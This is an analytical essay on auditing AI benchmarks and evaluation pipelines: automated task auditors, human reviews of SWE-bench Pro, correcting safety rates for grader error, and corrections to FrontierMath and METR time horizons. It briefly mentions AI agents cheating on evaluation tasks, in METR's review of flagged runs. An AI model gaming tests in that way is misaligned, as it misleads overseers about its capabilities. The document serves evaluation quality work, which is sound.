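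*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, in which a language model inspects one benchmark task at a time. In static mode, the model reads the task, the reference answer and the grading code. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of an agent's attempt and the test results. On average, static mode gave a "major" rating to 53% of the issues that trajectory mode rated as major. If the trajectory ratings are right, a reviewer without outputs can still find about half of the serious problems.

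The other project is BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, GPT-5.4 found seven of 12 known defects from the benchmark's files alone and ten when it could also read an agent's programs. On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, the auditing models got only summaries of the agents' work, and the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of 24 known issues without the summaries and eight with them. Reviewers should therefore ask for full outputs and be cautious about relying on summaries.

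### Three designs

Auto Benchmark Audit is the broadest of the three audits compared here. Wang and colleagues applied static mode to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a new session for each task. The model rated issues by whether five hypothetical competent developers could work out what the tests require from the instructions, without seeing the tests. An issue is minor if they could do so with some effort, and major if it would be almost impossible. By this standard, 25.7% of tasks had a major issue and another 15.1% had only minor ones.

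One major issue was in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. According to the answer key, Fra Angelico painted a certain Annunciation for a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence. A person checked the finding and agreed with the auditor.

BenchGuard covers fewer tasks. In a single call, a model checks four parts of a task for contradictions between them. BenchGuard's taxonomy assigns each defect to one of those parts.

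| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference solution | It reports a correlation where the task needs a different statistic |
| Evaluation | The grading code | It looks for drug names, although the task asks for chemical structures in a text notation |
| Instruction | The wording of the task | It names a different data file from the one the reference solution uses |
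| Environment | The software or machine | A required package is missing |

To keep the list of findings manageable, the model must combine findings that a single repair would resolve and split any finding whose parts could be repaired separately.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that used much more human labour. It covered SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model changes real software and must pass hidden tests. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These then went through two separate reviews. In the first, agents ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. The first review upheld 200 flags (27.4%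 of the benchmark) and the second upheld 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

| | Auto Benchmark Audit | BenchGuard | OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people validated it | They checked samples and compared findings with maintainers' repairs | Benchmark authors confirmed 12 defects, and experts' revisions served as a second yardstick | A researcher and five engineers per task reviewed every flag |
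| False alarms | 9% to 27% of 56 major findings | About 53% of 383 findings on BIXBench | 13% to 30% of the filter's 286 flags |
| Known faults missed | 4 to 7 of 21 | 1 to 4 of 24 | Not measured |
| Cost | About $0.60 per task | $0.29 per task for five models | Not published |

### False alarms and missed faults

The rows of that table use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the three designs. For Auto Benchmark Audit, reviewers agreed fully with 41 of the 56 major findings, agreed partly with ten and rejected five. That is a false-alarm rate of 9%, or 27% if partial agreement also counts as a false alarm. In one rejected finding, the auditor had objected that the answer key for a task asking for official web sources contained a personal copy of a code repository.

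If the same rates held everywhere, roughly 19% to 23% of tasks would have a real major issue, instead of 25.7%. But the 56 findings came from prominent benchmarks of coding, office work, science and similar skills, and none from the safety category, which had the highest rate of major issues (42.2%), or the medical one (41.5%). The safety figure can't be treated as an established defect rate until somebody has checked a sample of the safety findings.

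Such a check is more urgent because the auditor found major issues in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. A flaw in a shared grader could affect nearly every task, but so could a bug in the software that collected the files for the auditor. Reading five tasks from each benchmark would probably show which was responsible.

To measure missed faults, Wang and colleagues compared the audit's findings with repairs proposed by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2. These repairs are useful evidence because the maintainers proposed them for their own reasons, without seeing the audit. The repairs covered 21 issues, and trajectory mode found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The paper lists one of the 14 as not addressed by the repairs, and excluding it gives 13 of 20.

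BenchGuard's 12 confirmed defects can't serve the same purpose, because BenchGuard itself found them. The BIXBench comparison is better. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the experts' changes into 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of these issues, while the best single model found 13. Another language model judged whether each finding matched an issue, and the count depends somewhat on which model is used. The five-model total was 19 with one alternative judge and 17 with another.

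One reason for caution about the BIXBench result is that some of the BenchGuard team work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks. Another is that none of the 24 issues was in the grading code or the software environment, so the result doesn't show how well BenchGuard would find an error handler that returns "safe". Of those issues, 21 were gaps in the instructions and three were errors in reference solutions.

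Those 20 issues came from 383 findings, 111 of which at least partly matched an expert's change. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 themselves and judged that 24 pointed to real contradictions, representing five separate problems, and that 44 were valid but wouldn't affect a score. The remaining 204, or 53% of all findings, were false alarms: vague complaints, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting took less than an hour, so a high false-alarm rate is tolerable if each finding cites the lines it refers to.

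In OpenAI's audit, the agents and researcher rejected 86 of the filter's 286 flags, and the engineers rejected 37. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This probably refers only to the 200 tasks whose flags the agents and researcher upheld, since the engineers upheld only 249 of the 286 flags.

Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the deeper review, so OpenAI can't say how many faults its filter missed, and the 30% estimate in effect treats that number as zero. Mixing 50 unflagged tasks into the engineers' workload would have given an estimate of the missed faults and shown whether the engineers were calling tasks broken partly because they expected them to be.

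Static mode gave a major rating to 85 of the same 731 tasks, or 11.6%. Adding the 142 with only minor issues brings the total to 31%, close to OpenAI's estimate. Two audits of the same benchmark can therefore differ threefold or nearly agree, depending on whether they count minor issues as faults. The similar totals may also be a coincidence, because the audits may have flagged different tasks.

Model calls are cheap enough that cost is seldom a good reason to skip an automated audit. At $0.60 per task, auditing all 34,285 tasks would cost about $21,000, and auditing the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $300. Human review is more expensive. OpenAI's engineers made at least 1,430 separate judgements (five for each of 286 tasks), which probably cost far more than the automated filter.

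### Whether failures drew the flags

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing every task that trajectory mode had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. They conclude that faulty tasks had distorted the results.

Removing tasks raises a model's score whenever it did worse on those tasks than on the rest. If *f* is the share of tasks removed, *s* the model's original score and *q* its score on the removed tasks, the rise is

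*f*(*s* − *q*) / (1 − *f*)

The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. The rounded scores on the new leaderboard imply that the filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks, and that this system had passed roughly a third of those. With *f* = 0.2, *s* = 0.792 and *q* = 0.33, the formula gives a rise of 11.6 points.

The system may have failed the flagged tasks because they were faulty, but the auditor may also have flagged some of them because the system failed. A model that reads an unsuccessful attempt may be biased toward attributing the failure to the task, and so mistake a hard task for an unfair one. Static mode, which doesn't include attempts, flagged only 57 of the 500.

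Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and counted how many flagged tasks the agents had passed. On most benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged a fair number of passed tasks, sometimes more than static mode did. This shows that the auditor doesn't flag only failed tasks, but it may still flag them disproportionately. It could be twice as likely to flag a failed task as a passed one and still flag many passed ones.

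In a hand check, reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the serious flags were justified, whatever prompted them. Removing only the tasks with major issues raises the leading system's score by 4.9 points, to 84.1%. Also removing the tasks with minor issues brings the gain to 11.6 points, but by the audit's own definition, a competent developer could solve those tasks. The 4.9-point gain is therefore easier to defend as a correction, while the additional gain may come partly from making the test easier.

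If the auditors checked failures more closely than they looked for undeserved passes, as in the regrading of CORE-Bench, the corrected score could be too high even if every flag were right.

OpenAI's audits have the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the 362 tasks that models usually passed, where lenient tests would be easier to find. On SWE-bench Pro, the filter that selected tasks also used failure records. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%.

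SWE-bench Pro also shows that a model can pass a broken task. OpenAI reports that the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, and failed 144. If 249 tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 105 of them. Lenient tests are the main fault in at most about 69 of the broken tasks, so the model passed at least 36 with a different main fault, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or because it had seen the solution in training. Without the 249 tasks, its score could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

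Repairing the flagged tasks and rerunning the models is a better test than removing the tasks, because a capable model should start to pass tasks that were only faulty, while hard tasks will stay hard. The developers of ScienceAgentBench did this after BenchGuard's audit. Tu and colleagues list five score changes between the old and new versions, four increases of 0.3 to 2.0 points and one decrease of 1.9 points. The decrease suggests that the old version had given some undeserved credit as well as withholding credit that was due. But the benchmark has only 102 tasks, so each change amounts to two tasks or fewer, and chance could explain much of the difference.

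### Replies and corrected releases

ScienceAgentBench gave the clearest response to an audit, confirming all 12 defects and then releasing a corrected version, ScienceAgentBench-Verified. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the release is not fully independent support for their findings, because the repairs started from what BenchGuard had flagged.

The maintainers of ProgramBench, in which models must rebuild programs from scratch, gave a less conclusive response. BenchGuard reported 114 likely problems in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some of the examples they received and were still examining the others when the paper appeared, so Tu and colleagues call these findings preliminary. OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Pro includes no reply from that benchmark's developers, but it retracts OpenAI's earlier advice to use the benchmark.

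An audit can reach the public in four forms, and a thorough one uses several.

| Form | Main use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Explains the findings and their effect on the claim | Readers can't check the verdicts from the text alone |
| Repository with scripts | Lets others repeat the calculations | Few people will read it, and the scripts may stop working |
| Issue to the maintainers (an entry in the project's list of bugs) | Puts each fault in front of someone who can repair it | Users of the published score may never see it |
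| Corrected release | Gives later evaluations a better test | New scores aren't comparable with old ones |

For the refusal test, the engineer should report the token limit and the error handler as separate issues, put the regraded results in a repository, and write a short report for people who saw the "100% safe" claim. The laboratory should publish its corrected percentage where it published the original.

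Maintainers should keep the old version available alongside a corrected release. A person also needs to approve the repairs, because a repair can change which skill the benchmark tests. ScienceAgentBench instructions required chemical structures, but the grader checked for drug names. Its developers could have resolved the contradiction by changing the instructions to require names or the grader to check structures, but these would have tested different skills.

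Wang and colleagues warn that a developer could use a published list of faulty tasks to exclude only those that hurt its score. They try to prevent this by releasing every finding with its evidence and by recalculating leaderboards under stated rules. A developer that reports a score on a reduced benchmark should name the list it used, remove every task on it and also give the original score.

### A record of the audit's own mistakes

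Auditors make mistakes, and they usually correct them before anyone else sees the results. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a chronology of these mistakes, because otherwise readers can't distinguish an audit that caught its errors from one that never looked for any. They specify eight fields for each entry. The same format suits faults that an outside reviewer finds, such as the failed judge calls in the invented example.

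| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifier and class of fault | GRADE-01, failed call treated as a verdict |
| 2. Date and means of discovery | 14 September 2026. The engineer traced one response and found an error in place of the judge's reply. She then counted the responses on each path: 150 by keyword, none by the judge, 50 by the error handler |
| 3. Results affected | The new model on the refusal test. The earlier model's log contains all the judge's replies, so its score stands |
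| 4. Symptom in the published numbers | "100% safe", with no error message and a pass on the 95% rule |
| 5. Origin | Present in the first version of the grading code, not introduced by a repair |
| 6. Repair and regression test | Token limit raised from 5 to 16. A failed call now gives "ungraded" and blocks the final percentage. A new test forces a rejected call and expects "ungraded", and it fails on the old code |
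| 7. Score before and after | 200 of 200 (100%) before, 180 of 200 (90%) after. The release decision changes from pass to fail |
| 8. Remaining status | Fixed |

Readers need fields 4 and 7 to know what the wrong number was and how much the correction changed it. An entry that said only "fixed error handling in the judge" would be true, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the fix reversed a release decision.

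Field 2 needs more detail than "code review" so that other teams can see how the fault was found and which check to copy. Field 5 matters because repairs can cause new faults, as happened to Li and colleagues with one of their own scorers. The last field can also read "disclosed but unfixed" or "out of scope", with a reason. The chronology ends with the number of entries, how many faults came from repairs and which faults remain.

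The engineer should also list the checks that found nothing, because a short chronology may reflect few checks rather than a clean pipeline.

### Openness, access and interests

An auditor has to show readers the task, the test and often the right answer so that they can verify a finding. Developers may then train on that material, either deliberately or because they unintentionally collected it from the web. One faulty task in Terminal-Bench 2 asks for a way to control a virtual machine's keyboard, but the hidden test accepts only a connection at one particular file path. The published finding includes the path, so a model trained on it can pass the task without inferring the requirement.

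Publishing the full evidence for a public benchmark does little extra harm, because the tests are already online and the maintainers can change the grading path when they repair the task. For a private test, the engineer can give the full evidence to the laboratory and a trusted third party, and publish an identifier, the type of fault and the change in score for each item. She can illustrate the report with a few items that the laboratory agrees to retire. If the fault lets harmful answers past the keyword rule, she should also wait for the repair before describing the fault in detail.

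Secrecy, however, means readers have to trust the auditor, who may have a stake in the result. OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. Removing tasks with overly strict tests would probably raise its models' scores, and declaring a benchmark broken gives a developer an excuse for a poor result. But OpenAI also has some reason to want accurate tests, because it uses such results in its safety decisions, and a faulty test that makes a model look weak could lead it to release the model with too few safeguards. The five engineers per task are some protection, although OpenAI chose and trained them. Publishing all 286 identifiers with both sets of verdicts would be better protection, since anyone could then recheck a sample.

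An outside auditor may have no stake in the score, but the laboratory controls the code, the outputs and the unreleased model, and it may not invite her back after a harsh report. A reviewer who needs no permission can publish whatever she likes, but she sees much less. Neither position is clearly better. Public files are enough to find a faulty answer key, but only someone with the logs could have shown what happened with the failed judge calls.

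Written terms can make the engineer less dependent on the laboratory. Before she starts, both sides should agree that she will get the raw outputs, that her fee doesn't depend on her conclusions, and that she may publish by a fixed date. The laboratory may correct factual errors and ask her to remove hazardous details, but it may not edit her judgements. If it refuses one of her requests, she reports the refusal. An account of a commissioned review, such as METR's of OpenAI's risk methodology for its open-weight gpt-oss models, should include what the reviewers could see, what they recommended and which recommendations the developer adopted.

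## What a flaw in the pipeline means for the reported number

The engineer who audited the "100% safe" claim had the logs, so she could replace the wrong figure with a better one. Most readers can't do this, and may learn only that nobody ever ran a real response through a laboratory's judge. They then have to decide how much to trust a score that could still be correct.

The argument for trusting the reported number less has two premises. The first is that a score supports a claim only if the pipeline would probably have given a different score had the claim been false. The second is that readers can't tell whether it would have if a grading path is untested, a baseline is missing or a threshold is unexplained. If both premises hold, the score supports the claim less than it appears to, but the claim may still be true.

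### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a new model responds safely to either 97% or 90% of harmful requests, and a reader thinks the two rates equally likely. To pass the 95% rule, the model must give at least 190 safe responses out of 200. If the pipeline works, a 97% model passes about 96% of the time and a 90% model only 0.8% of the time. A pass is therefore about 120 times as likely from the safer model, so a reader who sees one can be 99% sure that the model's rate is 97%.

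Now add a probability *u* that the grading code passes every model, as it did when all the calls to the judge failed. A pass is then only

(*u* + 0.96(1 − *u*)) / (*u* + 0.008(1 − *u*))

times as likely from the safer model.

| Chance that the code passes everything | How many times likelier a pass is from the safer model | Reader's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 99% |
| 5% | 17 | 94% |
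| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A 10% doubt about the code cuts the ratio from 120 to 9. An unsafe model hardly ever passes a sound test by luck, so if one does pass, a broken grader is the most likely explanation, even when the chance of a broken grader is small. The reader in that row can still be 90% confident, so ignoring the score altogether would be an overreaction. But she has to guess *u*, because the frequency of such faults is unknown.

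The laboratory can check the pipeline by running it on a model that ought to fail, such as one trained to comply with every request. If that model also scores 96%, the new model's figure is worthless. If it scores close to zero, the code doesn't pass everything. Li and colleagues considered a related method, planting faults in a pipeline to see whether they change the result, and pointed out that it works only for auditors who already know which faults to plant. Running a model that ought to fail doesn't require that knowledge, but it exposes only gross faults, because a judge can catch blatant compliance and still miss a harmful answer written in cautious language.

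### What each kind of flaw leaves unknown

Untested grading paths fit the argument best, because a fault in one can change the reported number without changing anything else the reader sees. This is why Li and colleagues list only silent faults. They treat a crash or an absurd result as a software quality problem, since anybody can notice it. They also argue that a silent fault does more harm in an audit of a benchmark than in the benchmark itself, because readers use the audit to decide whether to trust the benchmark.

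A score can be accurate even if the evaluation lacks a trivial baseline. GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks of τ-bench was a correct count of the tasks it passed, but readers couldn't know that an agent that does nothing would score slightly higher until somebody ran one. A missing reference file is less serious because it undermines only the claim that the new model is no worse than the old one.

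The argument applies least well to unexplained thresholds. A reader who knows that 192 of 200 responses were safe can ignore the word "pass" and apply her own release rule. She can't tell whether the laboratory would have chosen a lower threshold if the score had been 94%, so the pass adds nothing to the score. The judge's cut-off is different because it helps to produce the score. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.45 lowered the score from 96% to 94%, and a reader without the judge's scores can't work out the result at another cut-off.

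A reader could label the result for these flaws instead of deducting points. Li and colleagues designed their six checks as a rule for withholding conclusions, and they give each result one label according to the checks it fails. Their XSTest results are "scorer-unvalidated" because nobody had counted the refusals that the ten text patterns missed. The invented laboratory's 96% would deserve the same label, and the reader would at least know what to ask for.

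### Flaws that don't matter, errors that cancel and rankings that survive

Many flaws barely affect the reported number, so a critic who assumes that a flaw invalidates the result will usually be wrong. Berriche and colleagues found that changing the rule for extracting answers usually changed a score only slightly, though it changed one model's score by almost 80 points.

A reader can sometimes tell whether a flaw matters by assuming it had the largest possible effect on the result. The 50 responses that the judge failed to grade left the safe rate somewhere between 75% and 100%. That range supports a claim that the model is safe at least 70% of the time, however the judge would have graded them, but it doesn't support a claim of 95%. Whether a flaw is material therefore depends partly on the claim, and a laboratory that passes by a single response can dismiss few flaws as immaterial.

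Errors may also cancel. On the 300 labelled responses, the judge with a cut-off of 0.50 missed 9% of the harmful ones and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. If *h* is the share of responses that are harmful, the two kinds of error are equally common when

0.09*h* = 0.03(1 − *h*)

which gives an *h* of 25%. At that share, the judge's total is right even though some of its verdicts are wrong. If 10% of the responses are harmful, it overstates the harm by 1.8 percentage points, and if half are, it understates it by 3. A laboratory that found its errors cancelling for one model therefore can't assume that they will for the next, particularly if the next is more dangerous.

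The best of the three objections is that a judge can rank models correctly even when the rates it reports are wrong. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, it will flag a share of 0.03 + 0.88*h*, where *h* is the true share. The flagged share rises with *h*, so the order of the models is correct, though the gaps between them shrink by 12%. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is safer.

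A flawed judge can be relied on to rank models correctly only if its error rates are the same for each model. Suppose 8% of one model's responses are harmful and the judge detects 90% of them, while 12% of another's are harmful and the judge detects half, perhaps because it shares the second model's tendencies. Ignoring false alarms, the judge flags 7.2% of the first model's responses and 6% of the second's, so the more harmful model looks safer. Rankings did change when Berriche and colleagues standardised their settings, and again when Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks. Even a correct ranking may not be enough for a release decision, which usually depends on a model's absolute score, because the top-ranked model can still fail a safety test.

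### The direction of the error

The same strict grader can be cautious in one test and reckless in another.

| Purpose of the test | If the grader misses what it should count | If the grader counts what it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Measure harmful responses | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks more harmful, and release may be delayed |
| Rule out a dangerous ability | The model looks less capable than it is | The model looks more capable, and may get safeguards it doesn't need |
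| Advertise a useful ability | The developer undersells its model | Customers buy something worse than they expected |

Both dangerous cases are in the middle column of the table. In a refusal test, a grader that misses a harmful answer raises the reported safe rate. In a test of a dangerous ability, a grader that rejects a correct solution lowers the reported score, and the developer may then cite the low score as evidence that the model can't do the task. Whether a strict grader is reassuring therefore depends on what the score is used for.

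Correcting grading errors in CORE-Bench raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce scientific papers, which isn't a dangerous skill. If it were, and a developer had set the danger threshold at 80%, the faulty grader would have wrongly put the model below the threshold.

Developers probably investigate unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. On a refusal test, they would reread the responses the judge flagged and ignore the ones it passed. On a test meant to rule out a risk, a low score is welcome, so developers have no commercial reason to look for correct answers that the grader rejected. An outside reviewer should look for those first.

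METR checks for errors that would make a model's score too low or too high. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team adjusts the agent's software beforehand to remove spurious failures and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough token budget. It also uses language models, keyword searches and its own reading to find runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. This takes one to two weeks per model, for about a thousand runs.

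Grading is a particular weakness of safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor found that 51% of the issues it identified in these benchmarks involved grading. They attribute this to complicated grading by LLM judges and rubrics. Their grading category includes both tests that reject valid answers and tests that accept bad ones, so the 51% doesn't show whether the benchmarks make models look too safe or too harmful.

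### Correcting a rate for grader error

If someone has measured how often the grader is wrong, the reported rate can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. The flagged responses consist of harmful ones that the grader caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

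Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

If the grader has a specificity of 0.99 and flags 5% of a model's responses, the most the 95% rule allows, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.04. The corrected rate then depends on the grader's sensitivity.

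| Sensitivity | True share of harmful responses | True safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| 0.81 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.60 | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| 0.30 | 13.8% | 86.2% |

The model meets the rule only if the grader catches at least 81% of harmful responses. If the laboratory never measured sensitivity, its report gives no basis for choosing among 4.3%, 6.8% and 13.8%. The formula gives a minimum true rate of 4.0%, which assumes the grader caught every harmful response. It gives no useful maximum, and a safety claim needs one.

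Specificity matters just as much when harmful responses are rare. With sensitivity at 0.60, raising specificity from 0.99 to 1 increases the corrected rate from 6.8% to 8.3%, and lowering it to 0.95 reduces the corrected rate to zero. At 0.94 the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible, so chance has distorted the figures or one of the error rates is wrong for these responses.

The correction also makes the result less precise. A rate of 10 flagged responses out of 200 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.59, the denominator when sensitivity is 0.60, raises that to 2.6, so the 95% interval around 6.8% runs from roughly 2% to 12%. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain. If the laboratory estimated 0.60 by testing the grader on 100 harmful responses, the real value could easily be 0.50 or 0.69, which would make the corrected rate 8.2% or 5.9%.

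Getting the harmful responses is a harder problem. A fairly safe model produces few of them, so a laboratory will be tempted to use responses from a model with no safeguards. Those are likely to be blatant, so the grader will look more sensitive than it is to the subtler failures of the model under test. On a suite of 200, people could read all 190 responses that the grader passed instead of using the formula. The formula is more useful on a suite of 20,000, where they can label random samples of the passed and flagged responses.

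The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model it is applied to. If they aren't, each model needs its own labelled sample.

### Errors in the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. A model submits its answer as a short Python function. Grading is automatic, so a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong.

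Epoch AI found the faults in its own benchmark. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked them. The corrected version appeared a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

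| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

That makes 147 changes to an original 350 problems, or 42%. If every error had caused the grader to reject a right answer, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The actual limit was probably higher, since a model might reach the same wrong answer as the key, or an error might not affect the answer.

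Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the model rankings were similar in the new version but the scores were higher across the board. Claude Fable 5, the leader when the new version came out, got 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old scores would still have been a reasonable guide to choosing the best model for mathematics, but anyone who used them to argue that the hardest problems were still out of reach would have been relying partly on mistakes in the answer key.

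This is surprising in mathematics, which had the lowest share of tasks with major issues (13.2%) of the nine fields in the audit by Wang and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 42%, which may include errors that the audit would have called minor. But FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, so they are also slow to check.

Most outsiders couldn't help find wrong answers because only 12 of the problems are public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has models on the leaderboard, has exclusive access to some of the others, so it was better placed than the public to notice a bad answer. Epoch AI discloses this arrangement and has kept the old version available.

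### METR's time horizons

METR's correction concerned the statistics and left the tasks and the grading alone. To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR fits a curve in which the chance of completing a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit is supposed to find the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The old code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², a technique called regularization, and so favoured curves that were too flat.

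For a strong model, most of METR's tasks are shorter than *h*. The curve has to match a high success rate on those tasks, so if it is too flat, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates *h*. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than *h*, and a curve that is too flat understates it. The errors therefore widened the gap on the chart between old models and new ones.

METR corrected a mistake in its analysis code on 3 March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The post presents the mistake as METR's own and doesn't say who noticed it. An outsider could have found it in the analysis code and data, which METR publishes, but not in the chart, because a horizon that is 20% too long looks plausible.

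The same flaw had the opposite effect on METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. This horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With an *h* of 12 hours, it is 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5, which gives a flatter curve. The flatter curves therefore tended to understate what models could do reliably while overstating what recent models could do half the time. For someone worried about dangerous autonomy, only the overstatement errs on the side of caution.

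After finding one mistake, METR looked for other choices that might matter as much. The table gives some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One value of β shared by all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
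| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row uses a better record than the model really had, yet the model's horizon falls by a quarter, because a few failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the whole curve. The private-task result comes mostly from four optimisation tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on and its predecessor didn't. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply reflects how much weight a few tasks carry.

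Each of these choices changes the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than the acknowledged mistake changed any model's. Most of the reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, though METR notes that they generally stay inside its confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two either way. If several defensible choices all give figures below the published one, the published one is probably too high, even if the interval covers them all. METR also reports that the version with a shared β best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The adjustment for task lengths is much less certain, and METR warns against relying on it.

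The conclusion that time horizons have grown quickly still holds after the correction. If they double about every four months, a 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, so models reached a given horizon less than six weeks later than reported. Even the 40% drop on private tasks would make the date only about three months later.

Forecasts from METR's data are uncertain, and were before the correction. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted four different growth curves to METR's earlier data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but one levelled off while the others kept rising at different speeds. Forecasters therefore have to choose between them based on what they believed beforehand.

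Claims about the 80% horizon are also shaky. The reanalysis distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random, which might be unusually hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. In the comments on the post, a statistician who works with METR said that his own statistical model, using the random-task definition, produced horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's published values. He thought the disagreement might come from tasks whose length someone had estimated without timing a person. Anyone basing a policy on the 80% figure would need to specify which definition they were using.

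METR also couldn't settle on one value for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the trouble there was how to count cheating.

### What the rules require of evaluation evidence

Evaluation results now have legal uses in the European Union. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre list several in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks are expected to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. They also help determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which gives the providers of those models extra duties.

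Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that people trust benchmarks too much. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they test. Because they selected publications that criticise benchmarks, their review is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

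The Act's own requirements cover some of the records that a reviewer needs.

| Provision | What it requires | What a developer could still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, high-risk systems | Testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | The data behind the threshold |
| Annex IV, high-risk systems | Test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed | Evidence that the grader works |
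| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing | Grader tests and a stored baseline |
| Annex XI, the same models | A detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including criteria, metrics and how the developer identifies limitations | The grader's measured error rates |

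None of these provisions expressly requires a developer to test its grader on known answers or to keep the results of an earlier run for comparison. Article 9 comes closest to addressing the concerns about thresholds, because it amounts to a form of preregistration. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

Li and colleagues read Article 55 more generously. They group it with the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654, and describe all three as calling for reproducible records of what the developer measured, how, and with what uncertainty. Article 55 doesn't mention uncertainty, though requiring such records would be sensible. They are right that none of the three prescribes a particular academic benchmark.

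The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further by calling for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and in many cases for independent outside evaluators. A regulator could reasonably argue that a grader nobody has tested on real output fails on internal validity. The company could reply that the code doesn't specify a test for graders, so the outcome would depend on how strictly officials interpret "internal validity".

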